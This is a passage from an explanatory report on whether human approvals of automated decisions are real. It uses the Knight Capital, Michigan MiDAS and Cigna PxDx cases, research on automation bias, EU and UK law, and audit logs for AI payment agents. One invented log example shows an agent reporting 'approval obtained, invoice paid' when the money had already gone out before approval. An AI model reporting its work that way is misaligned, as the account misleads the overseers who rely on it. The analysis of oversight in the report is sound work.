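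At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff. The emails referred to SMARS and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by the time the market opened at 9:30, and nobody had acted on them. The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and that staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Power Peg was a function that Knight had retired nine years earlier, so a busy reader probably wouldn't have seen the emails as a reason to stop trading.

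After the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders that customers had not asked for. In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in others. It lost over $460 million.

Senior staff did notice large positions building up in one account as the market opened. That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. Knight also had no procedure for such an incident. Its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS continued trading, and in one attempt to fix it they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. More orders then activated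 Power Peg on those servers too.

The SEC concluded that a procedure for including the emails in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the losses. "Could" seems right, since the technicians chose the wrong fix even after the trouble was obvious, and an employee who opened an email at 8:05 might not have found the fault by 9:30. But the employee wouldn't have needed to find it if they had the authority to keep SMARS disconnected until somebody did. The 89 minutes before the market opened were ample time to make that decision.

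Knight had not asked anyone to approve these orders, and the emails weren't requests for a decision. The case therefore involves warnings that didn't tell staff they had a decision to make, rather than a refusal that came too late. Connecting the account limit to the order system would have stopped much of the trading without anyone reading an email. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

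### Michigan's fraud notices

The people who missed the emails at Knight worked for the company that lost the money, whereas the notices in Michigan went to members of the public. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud by people who had claimed unemployment benefits. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed the agency's decision rules, known as logic trees.

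When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claimant's account and an employer's wage records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had ten days to answer if they had chosen electronic correspondence and fourteen if they used paper. If they didn't answer in time, they were found to have knowingly misled the agency. MiDAS then issued notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpaid benefits. Claimants had 30 days to protest. After that, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

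The questionnaire did not warn claimants that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding. The agency's earlier form had included that warning, and CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended making the consequences clear. For people with electronic accounts, the agency posted the questionnaire on its website and sent an email telling them to check their account. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, argued that the generic email gave no sign that anything important was waiting.

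The court's account of individual claimants shows notices failing at different stages.

| Claimant | What happened to the notices | How the claimant reported finding out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patti Jo Cahoo | She periodically deleted the agency's emails and didn't read letters in her online account | Around the time of her bankruptcy |
| Kristen Mendyk | The agency wrote to an old address, and the post office returned several letters | When she tried to claim benefits again |
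| Michelle Davison | The post office returned a notice, and the agency did not resend the questionnaire after she updated her address | When the agency took her tax refund |
| Hyon Pak | Someone opened his online account on the day the agency posted its findings | When the agency took his tax refund |

The claimants were partly at fault. Cahoo had agreed to check her account, and Mendyk accepted that she should have kept her address current. But Cahoo's benefits had ended in 2013, so she had little reason to look when the questionnaire arrived in May 2014. A year later, MiDAS charged her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

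Pak's case shows the limits of a record of opening. He couldn't remember seeing the notices, and his wife may have been the one who opened the account. In Davison's case, the agency ignored a record it had. A returned letter is about the clearest evidence of failed delivery there is, yet two weeks after she gave the agency her new address, it issued another fraud finding without first asking her the questions again.

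### The 93% and the 44%

People often compare two MiDAS error rates, 93% in cases it decided alone and 44% in cases that involved staff. Both have official backing, but they come from different reviews.

The higher figure, 93%, became public in December 2016, when Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported on a partial review of the fraud findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reported that the state had checked 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The computer system alone had decided these cases, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The agency's later director, Julia Dale, still cited 93% in an official letter that blamed the previous governor's administration for the system (Dale, 2023).

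*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the agency's final count, which covers 62,784 cases that people had not appealed.

| How the agency originally decided | Cases in the final review | Fraud findings reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

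The like-for-like comparison is therefore between 85% and 44%. Even this doesn't show that staff halved the error rate, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random, and those that reached an investigator may have differed from the start. Staff also applied the same logic trees as MiDAS, including the rule that an unanswered questionnaire meant fraud, so an investigator's name on a case is weak evidence of an independent decision.

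The agency said that in most reversals, people had not intended fraud but had still received benefits they weren't due. The District Court noted that MiDAS had no way to determine intent.

In cases with staff involvement, most reversals came from an error in handling earnings rather than from late or missing notices. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) breaks down the first 6,872. In 72% of them, the agency had wrongly spread a claimant's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, which made it look as if they had worked in weeks when they hadn't. In 15%, the agency reached the claimant during the review and got new information. In another 7.5%, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already in the file. In those last two groups, about 1,550 cases, the agency had decided before it heard something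 that mattered. Better notices would have helped many of those claimants, but they wouldn't have corrected the earnings errors.

### Refusing and contesting

The finance officer can refuse a payment because the company gave the officer that power. A claimant in Michigan could contest a fraud finding by giving the agency reasons to decide differently, and later by appealing to a judge, but had no power to refuse it.

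Failing to answer MiDAS's questionnaire led to a fraud finding, so the questionnaire looks a little like a veto window. But answering didn't necessarily prevent the finding, since some multiple-choice answers also produced one, even if the claimant indicated that the false information was unintentional.

The agency's own examiners were the people who could have refused, but MiDAS processed the fully automatic cases without their review. CSG had proposed that MiDAS only recommend decisions and that an examiner review each one. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so refusing would have taken more effort than agreeing, but each case would still have waited for a person to review it.

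Contesting a decision on time doesn't necessarily stop it from taking effect either. In December 2014, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency claimed $19,910 from Grant Bauserman, according to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He protested within the deadline, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. In September it reviewed the information he had sent, declared its findings void and later returned the money. Although he had been notified in time to protest and had done so, he lost the use of his refund for more than three months.

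Judges disagreed about whether other claimants had received notice in time, largely because they disagreed about when the loss occurred. The District Court held that the notices of determination came too late, because the agency had already ended people's right to benefits and demanded repayment. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, a 2023 appeal ruling on four claimants, the Sixth Circuit placed the loss months or years later, when the agency collected the money or denied new benefits. On that view, the claimants had notice and a chance to appeal before the loss. The appeal court gave two supervisors immunity without deciding whether the forms were constitutionally adequate.

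The agency stopped deciding fraud cases automatically in August 2015. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a federal settlement in which the agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, make reasonable attempts to contact claimants, and keep delaying collection while an appeal was pending. The delay matters most for someone in Bauserman's position, because a timely appeal then prevents the agency from collecting until the appeal is decided. A new state law also required a person to verify fraud findings, which addressed the separate problem that no examiner had been able to refuse a finding.

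A state court approved a $20 million settlement of Bauserman's class action on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan reported that more than 3,000 people were eligible for a share, while the agency acknowledged wrongly accusing roughly 40,000, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). One reason so few were eligible was a 2019 ruling that limited the class to people from whom the agency first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, as the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022) reports. The ruling left many people who had never had a proper chance to contest the agency's finding too late to join the lawsuit.

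## When a signed approval counts as a real decision

Suppose the company has fixed every fault described so far. The finance officer gets a request to approve the €48,000 payment while the money is still in the account. The money stays there until the officer answers, and clicking Reject would keep it there. The officer clicks Approve after two seconds, as they did for each of the other 299 payments that morning.

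The gate worked, but the sign-off may have been a nominal approval, meaning the person signing had no realistic chance to examine or reject the action. An officer who had half an hour, the original invoice and the right to refuse, but still didn't look, was careless, and the company can respond with training or discipline. If the officer never had time to look, training won't help, because the company designed the job that way.

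### How the chance to say no disappears

This officer takes four minutes to check an invoice, so they can check 60 payments in a four-hour morning. The other 240 go through unchecked, however conscientious the officer is.

Batch sign-off also makes refusing harder than approving. If one button approves 50 payments, an officer who doubts a single invoice may have to reject all 50 or remove that one by hand. Rejecting the whole batch delays the other 49 payments, and those suppliers will complain, while approving it draws no complaints until something goes wrong.

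The officer also needs information that doesn't come from the agent. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, "matches purchase order, low risk", and the agent misread the account number, the summary will reflect that error. Baum and Laux, who distinguish the gate from the veto, propose testing whether the person could have formed the same judgment without the system. They add that people can lose this independence even when the original documents are available. In their example, a hospital clinician has worked with an early-warning system for so long that the clinician has come to assess risk as the system does, even when overriding it.

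An employer can also punish staff for disagreeing with software. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used software to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient would need. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. Employees could still disagree with the software occasionally, but not often without risking discipline.

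Finally, the person may lack the authority to change the result. If choosing Reject only sends the payment to a manager who releases whatever arrives, the officer's objection can't stop the payment.

### Cigna's PxDx denials

The best-documented dispute about approval in name only involves Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, and a system it calls PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a doctor bills Cigna, the bill has one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list for that procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna to review claims, and Cigna sends a denial under the medical director's signature.

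In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Even if she had spent eight hours a day on them for 40 working days, she would have had under ten seconds for each. She could not have read each patient's file in that time, whether or not the 1.2-second average is exact. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases.

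Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that "a doc or nurse" did not review PxDx denials, and he defended this as efficient. An ordinary denial went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims until PxDx made it affordable to deny them. Before adding a test for nerve damage to the list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim.

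Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of Dopke's denials for a $350 vitamin D test. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the purpose of the test was to detect a deficiency. He then went to an outside reviewer, who read his medical record and decided, seven months after the test, that it was justified. Cigna then paid. Such an appeal can correct a nominal approval if someone files one, but Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would.

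### Cigna's reply

In a July 2023 rebuttal, Cigna described PxDx as a way to pay clinicians faster for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures (Cigna, 2023). In a longer statement, Cigna said that the process covers about 50 tests and treatments, that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all claims. The review happens after treatment, so Cigna denies payment rather than care. Cigna said most patients owe nothing extra because a provider in its network shouldn't bill them for the refused amount. It added that savings go to its clients and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

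These points bear more on how much harm PxDx did than on whether a doctor decided anything. If the 94% figure held in the two months that ProPublica examined, the 300,000 denials would be 6% of 5 million claims. Paying the other 4.7 million quickly required no medical judgment, and nobody objects to it, but a doctor's decision was meant to control the denials.

Cigna maintains that its medical directors review claims whose codes don't match, whereas Muney and the former doctors describe signing denials without a review. Neither account includes the number of flagged claims that a medical director decided to pay. That number would help settle the matter, because doctors who examined the claims should have approved some of them. Cigna's statement does explain that a physician can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code and get paid automatically. That helps when the first code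 was a mistake, but it also suggests that the code usually settled the outcome.

Cigna also says that PxDx is simple sorting technology and involves no algorithms or AI. A rule that compares two codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, though a very simple one. The distinction doesn't matter for refusal, because a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds has the same chance to reject one of them whether a lookup table or a language model prepared the list.

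### The lawsuit over PxDx

Cigna members sued the company in July 2023. Many of their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, so the case partly concerns what "decide" means. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions because they were the ones who used PxDx to deny claims.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument. He held that the plans' plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He reached the same result under a California law that allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. He added that, at 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors allegedly could not even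 oversee the algorithm.

The word "allegedly" matters because at this stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks only whether the conduct they describe would break the law. Cigna also won much of what it asked for. The court dismissed every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits because none had identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. It also found no real dispute that Cigna had not used PxDx on three of the six plaintiffs' claims, because Cigna sends a particular letter with each PxDx denial and had no such letters for those three. According to Courthouse News, the claim that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members went ahead, along with some plaintiffs' claims under California's unfair competition law.

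In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. That admission appears to conflict with a plan that assigns this determination to a medical director, although Cigna can still try to prove that its directors made it.

One more plaintiff left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), leaving two of the original six. Later that month, the parties asked for a slightly longer timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under that timetable, the plaintiffs would ask by 29 October for permission to sue on behalf of a class, and written arguments on that request would end in March 2027. At that time, the trial was set for 30 November 2027, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A second class action over PxDx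 is under way in Connecticut.

*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that Cigna members asked a federal court in California on 30 October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people. The court and timing match this case. No court has yet found that Cigna's doctors signed without reviewing.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Former Cigna doctors say they had no chance to use their own judgment. But people who have time, training and the original evidence also tend to follow a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias.

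In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade how suspicious breast X-rays looked. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each image. The suggestions were correct for the ten practice images, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
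| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | About 80% | About 20% |
| Moderately experienced | About 81% | About 25% |
| Very experienced | About 82% | About 45% |

The last column is effectively the rate at which radiologists overrode wrong suggestions. The most experienced group's rate was more than double the beginners', but they still gave the wrong grade in most of these cases. The two groups were almost equally accurate on normal cases, so a company that judges its reviewers by that accuracy wouldn't notice the difference in how often they override wrong suggestions. The sample is small, and radiologists may read less carefully in a study than in a clinic.

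Training in AI doesn't remove the effect either. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the other group. Because the cases were written, the physicians couldn't question a patient, which might have helped them catch some of the errors.

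Approval fatigue is a separate problem, in which people stop examining requests because there are so many and nearly all are fine. If three of the officer's 200 monthly payments are bad, clicking Approve every time is correct 98.5% of the time, so the officer gets almost no feedback that not reading is a mistake. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching cluttered images missed about 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

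The paid testers in Anthropic's study of coding agents stopped only about 14% of the dangerous commands. Trust in the agent and tiredness from being asked repeatedly probably both affected them, but the study can't separate the two because either could lead a tester to click yes.

### When human review helps

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Software gave each call a risk score, and call workers decided whether to open an investigation. A technical fault caused some wrong scores to be displayed, and nobody had told the workers. They were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

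Unlike Cigna's medical directors, as the former employees describe them, the workers had heard the allegation from the caller and could look at the family's records, so they could tell when a score conflicted with what they knew. That difference probably explains much of why they caught the errors. The fault was an accident, not an experiment, so other differences between the cases may also have mattered. Still, these were working professionals catching real errors. Needing a supervisor's approval made refusal harder but not impossible.

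*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the system at the task, and worse than the system alone when the system was better. This may be because people who know more than the system can tell which advice to reject.

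The finance officer may well be worse than the agent at matching invoice numbers but better at knowing that a supplier never changes banks in December. In a useful review, the officer would be asked about things like the supplier's habits. Van Terheyden's appeals were similar, since the outside reviewer had a medical question and the patient's record to answer it from. But the second Cigna doctor had also looked at his records, and used them to defend the denial.

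### Article 22 and token involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

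Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If any click by an employee counted as human involvement, an organisation could avoid the article by having someone approve every decision without reviewing it. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

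The EU's Court of Justice closed a related gap in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores how likely people are to repay loans. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having a loan officer sign whatever the score indicates therefore doesn't take the process outside Article 22.

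The same reasoning may apply to an agent that only recommends. If the person who gives final approval almost always follows the recommendation, the recommendation may be the relevant decision. The ruling sets no percentage, though, and frequent agreement could also mean that the recommendations are good.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud, and argued that employees in its risk team had examined the cases and made the decisions. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The employees worked remotely from Kraków, and no one had given the drivers a chance to explain in person. Uber had also not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had.

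These facts concern what the employees could know and do, and whether Uber could prove it. Uber had named a team and described a procedure, much as Cigna points to its medical directors, but the court wanted evidence that the team could have reached a different result. In the Ola case, the court also dealt with deductions from drivers' pay, earnings profiles and fraud scores. The drivers mainly won information about how the automated decisions worked.

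In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new text would list the situations in which an organisation may take solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also specify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This proposal is separate from the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, and the existing wording applies unless the EU adopts the proposal. Adoption would not settle the dispute over nominal approval, because the new text also uses "solely".

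### Meaningful involvement in UK law

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone deciding whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The government can also make regulations that define what counts as meaningful in particular cases.

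The Act also relaxes the rules. Organisations may now automate most of their significant decisions if they inform people, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. So organisations now have less reason to pretend that a person decided, at least where no sensitive data is involved.

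AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, gives more practical detail. It says reviewers should weigh up and interpret a recommendation rather than apply it routinely, consider all the input data available, and take other factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. The officer with 300 payments and a one-line summary would fail to meet most of these standards. But neither this guidance nor Article 22 would usually protect a supplier, because they concern decisions about individuals, and most suppliers are companies.

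### Logs, overrides and stop buttons in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem through system design. The three articles that matter most here apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits but probably not an agent that pays supplier invoices. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

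| Article | Main duty | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | The provider must make a system that can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | For most systems, whether the log identifies who approved an output |
| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, disregard or override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure | Whether each output has to wait for a person |
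| 26 | The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep logs under its control for at least six months | How much time a reviewer gets per case |

Article 14 also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. The experiments with radiologists and physicians suggest that awareness alone won't help much. A stop button doesn't undo what the system has already done, so an overseer may need both an override for the current case and a stop for everything that follows.

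The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, an organisation in the EU that relies on nominal approvals faces more legal risk under Article 22 than under the AI Act.

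### A prepared overseer or a required signature

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people better than Article 22 seems to. As Article 22 is worded, the test is whether a person took part in the decision, so an employee who rubber-stamps every output could satisfy it. The test under Article 14 is whether a person can oversee the system effectively. This comparison is the legal part of their argument that a well-prepared person with a veto may protect people better than someone whose approval is required but who gives it perfunctorily.

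This is only partly convincing as a reading of the law. Under the guidelines and the Amsterdam rulings, what the employee could do already matters, not just whether one was present, so in practice Article 22 requires more than its wording suggests. Article 14 also contains a gate, which applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. It generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Baum and Laux could answer that those two people are part of the decision process and that oversight is a separate role, though one person may hold both. But they would then be conceding that the Act's drafters thought some decisions need a gate.

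The practical claim is easier to test with numbers. A gate stops a bad payment if the reviewer recognises it, whereas a veto also depends on the reviewer looking in time:

share stopped by a gate = chance of recognising a bad payment

share stopped by a veto = chance of looking in time × chance of recognising a bad payment

Suppose there are 100 bad payments, and the perfunctory approver recognises 14% of them, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped. Suppose also that the prepared overseer recognises 80%, which is a guess, and looks in time in 60% of cases, as the officer with the fifteen-minute window did.

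| Arrangement | Bad payments stopped out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Perfunctory approver at a gate | 14 |
| Prepared overseer with a veto | 48 |
| Prepared overseer at a gate | 80 |

On these figures, Baum and Laux are right by a wide margin. The last row supports the strongest objection to them, which is that their comparison changes both the person's preparation and their position in the chain, and the gain comes entirely from the preparation. If the company can prepare someone well enough to use a veto, it can put the same person at a gate. With equal preparation, the veto can do no better than the gate, because a late review at a gate doesn't let the payment through.

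Citing Lisanne Bainbridge's classic work on automation, Baum and Laux accept that someone watching from outside has to stay vigilant without the engagement of taking part, which can make effective oversight harder. This is another argument against their own position, and it suggests that the 80% may be too high for a person who watches payments all day.

But preparation and position aren't independent, because a gate on every payment creates the workload that makes careful people perfunctory. At four minutes each, 200 payments take more than 13 hours a month, which one officer can manage, but 300 in a morning would require 20 hours of work. If the load cuts the officer's recognition rate at the gate below 48%, the prepared overseer with a veto stops more bad payments again. Cigna's medical directors would have had the same workload problem, since they could not have read 300,000 files in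 two months without many more colleagues.

That is a reason to have fewer approval gates, rather than to replace them all with vetoes. The company could require the officer's approval only for large payments and new bank accounts, which might be three a week, and give the officer the original documents and enough time for each. Small payments to known accounts could go out under a veto or later review, since a mistake would cost less. For an irreversible transfer of €48,000, required approval by a prepared person is the better protection, though it takes a few minutes of the officer's time and sometimes makes a supplier wait until the next day.

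Baum and Laux worry that a person who has to approve actions to keep a process running will lose critical distance from it. They propose layered oversight, in which a separate overseer looks at patterns instead of single cases. At the company, that could be someone outside the finance team who compares how often each approver says no, has the authority to halt the agent, and doesn't depend on the payments going out on time. This person would have a good chance of noticing that the officer had approved 300 payments in one morning.

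## What records show that a refusal was possible

An overseer from outside the finance team and an auditor who arrives months later both have to work from records, because neither was present when the officer clicked Approve. A line such as "approved by finance officer" shows that somebody using the officer's account approved the €48,000 payment, but not that a refusal would have stopped it.

Yue Zhao and colleagues argue in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "A finance officer can refuse payments" specifies none of these. A checkable claim might be that, under version 12 of the payment policy, the officer could have refused every supplier payment above €10,000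 in November before the bank executed it. The company and the reviewer should agree on the records and the rule before looking at the logs, so that neither can adjust them to suit the result.

### The evidence for each condition

Each of the four conditions for an effective refusal needs its own evidence.

| Condition | Claim about the payment | Record that supports it | Record that would refute it | Who holds it |
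| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | The officer learned of this payment while the money was in the account | An opening or answer before release, with a copy of the page the officer saw | A first opening after release | The team that runs the approval page |
| Authority | The officer's role allowed a refusal, and the payment system recognised it | The roles, rules and exceptions in force at that moment | An exemption that covered the payment, or a role that couldn't reject it | IT administrators |
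| Time | The officer had long enough to check and cancel | The opening and release times, with a timed check of a similar invoice | A release sooner after opening than a check takes | The approval page team and the bank |
| Effect on the outcome | A no would have kept the money in the account | An earlier rejection under the same workflow version, and a bank statement without that transfer | A transfer after a rejection | The approval page team and the bank |

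The most useful record of authority is a permission snapshot, a copy of the settings that the payment system saves as it handles the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends logging, for each action, the permissions the person had passed to the agent at that time, the rule that matched, and the approval status. Without a snapshot, the reviewer has to rebuild the settings from a history of changes, which may be incomplete.

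To judge whether the officer had notice, the reviewer needs the exact material the officer saw. *Challenges of Anomaly Detection in the Object-Centric Setting* (2024), which analysed a company's purchasing records, found purchase requests in which staff had deliberately proposed a lower amount, then raised it to match the order after managers approved it. The approvals were genuine, but for a different sum. A saved copy of the approval page, or a hash of it, would expose the change.

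The last condition is the hardest to document because the records of a payment the officer approved don't show what a rejection would have done. An earlier rejection is useful evidence if the workflow hasn't changed since. Otherwise, the company needs a live trial.

### Ten invented log lines

Suppose the policy requires the officer's approval for payments above €10,000, and the reviewer collects these lines from six systems. All ten are fictional.

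```
INVENTED EXAMPLE
 1  permissions     13:49:55  officer must approve payments over €10,000
 2  agent           13:49:58  request R-17: €48,000 for invoice 2291
 3  approval page   13:50:00  notice for R-17 sent to officer
 4  mail server     13:50:03  notice for R-17 delivered
 5  payment system  14:05:00  R-17 released as B-903, reason: no answer
 6  bank            14:05:02  B-903 executed, €48,000
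 7  approval page   14:06:00  officer opened R-17 for the first time
 8  approval page   14:09:40  officer approved R-17
 9  payment system  14:09:41  R-17 status: paid, approved by officer
10  agent           14:09:45  report: approval obtained, invoice paid
```

Somebody who looks up the payment the next day may see only line 9, which looks normal. The full sequence shows that the payment system released the money 4 minutes 40 seconds before the officer approved it.

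Line 1 supports the claim that the officer had authority. Lines 6 and 7 refute the claims about notice and time. The request arrived at 13:50:03, but the officer first opened it 58 seconds after the bank executed the payment. A rejection at 14:09:40 might have changed the status in line 9, but the bank had already sent the money. Line 5 also shows that the payment system caused this by treating the lack of a response as approval, so the company had a veto window instead of the approval gate its policy required.

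None of the lines records what the page displayed when the officer clicked Approve. If it displayed "Already paid, please confirm", the officer knowingly signed after the payment was made. If it displayed "Approve this payment?", the officer probably thought they could still refuse it.

### When two seconds prove nothing

A gap of 4 minutes 40 seconds is long enough to establish the order. But suppose the approval page had recorded the approval at 14:04:58, two seconds before the payment system recorded the release. Each system uses its own clock, and these two clocks might differ by up to five seconds:

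actual gap = recorded gap ± largest clock difference = 2 ± 5 seconds

Timestamps from two systems establish the order of events only if the recorded gap is larger than the most the clocks could differ. If the logs show a release two seconds after an approval, and the two clocks may differ by up to five seconds, the release could have come up to seven seconds after the approval or up to three seconds before it. If an administrator promises that every clock is within five seconds of the correct time, two clocks may differ by up to ten.

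In their survey of AI systems that help run online services, Zhao and colleagues list clock differences among the faults that make evidence unreliable even when no entry is missing. They add that reasoning can't recover information that nobody observed. Studying the two timestamps more closely won't help, so the reviewer needs another kind of record.

An identifier can show that an approval came before a log entry when timestamps can't. In a teaching example from *Auditable Claims*, an authorisation server records at 10:02:11 that a person approved an email. The agent logs the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logs its delivery at 10:02:15. The clocks could differ by five seconds, so these times wouldn't prove that approval came first. But the agent's entry contains the permission's identifier, g-5531. If the server created that identifier only when the person approved, the agent can't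 have written the entry before the approval.

The identifier R-17 in the payment log can't prove that the approval came before the release, because it existed before the officer decided. To prove that, the approval page would have to generate a random code when the officer clicks Approve, and the payment system would have to include that code in the release entry. The code would prove the order even if the clocks were wrong, provided nobody edited the entry later.

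Sequence numbers also work if one component numbers both events. If the shared log numbers the approval 41 and the release 42, it received them in that order. A payment system that released the money first and reported it late could still get number 42, so it has to obtain its number before contacting the bank. Numbers from two separate counters can't be compared. With a single counter, a jump from 42 to 44 also reveals a missing entry.

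### Six checks on the payment log

With reliable identifiers, a reviewer can match every transfer on the bank statement to a request and its decision, then search for patterns worth investigating. Each of the six patterns in this table can have an innocent explanation.

| Pattern to look for | Innocent explanation | What could confirm it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A transfer without an earlier decision | A rule exempts this kind of payment | The permission snapshot |
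| A transfer after a rejection | The supplier corrected the invoice, and the officer approved the new version | Hashes of the rejected and paid versions |
| An approval entered after the transfer | The officer approved by phone during an outage, and someone entered it later | A message or call record from before the transfer |
| An approval by a service account, which belongs to a program | The approval page submits the officer's click under its own account | The page's record of who had signed in |
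| A review much shorter than a timed check | The officer had already read the invoice elsewhere | Records of who opened the document |
| A long run without any rejection | Clerks correct bad invoices before the officer sees them | Records of invoices sent back to clerks |

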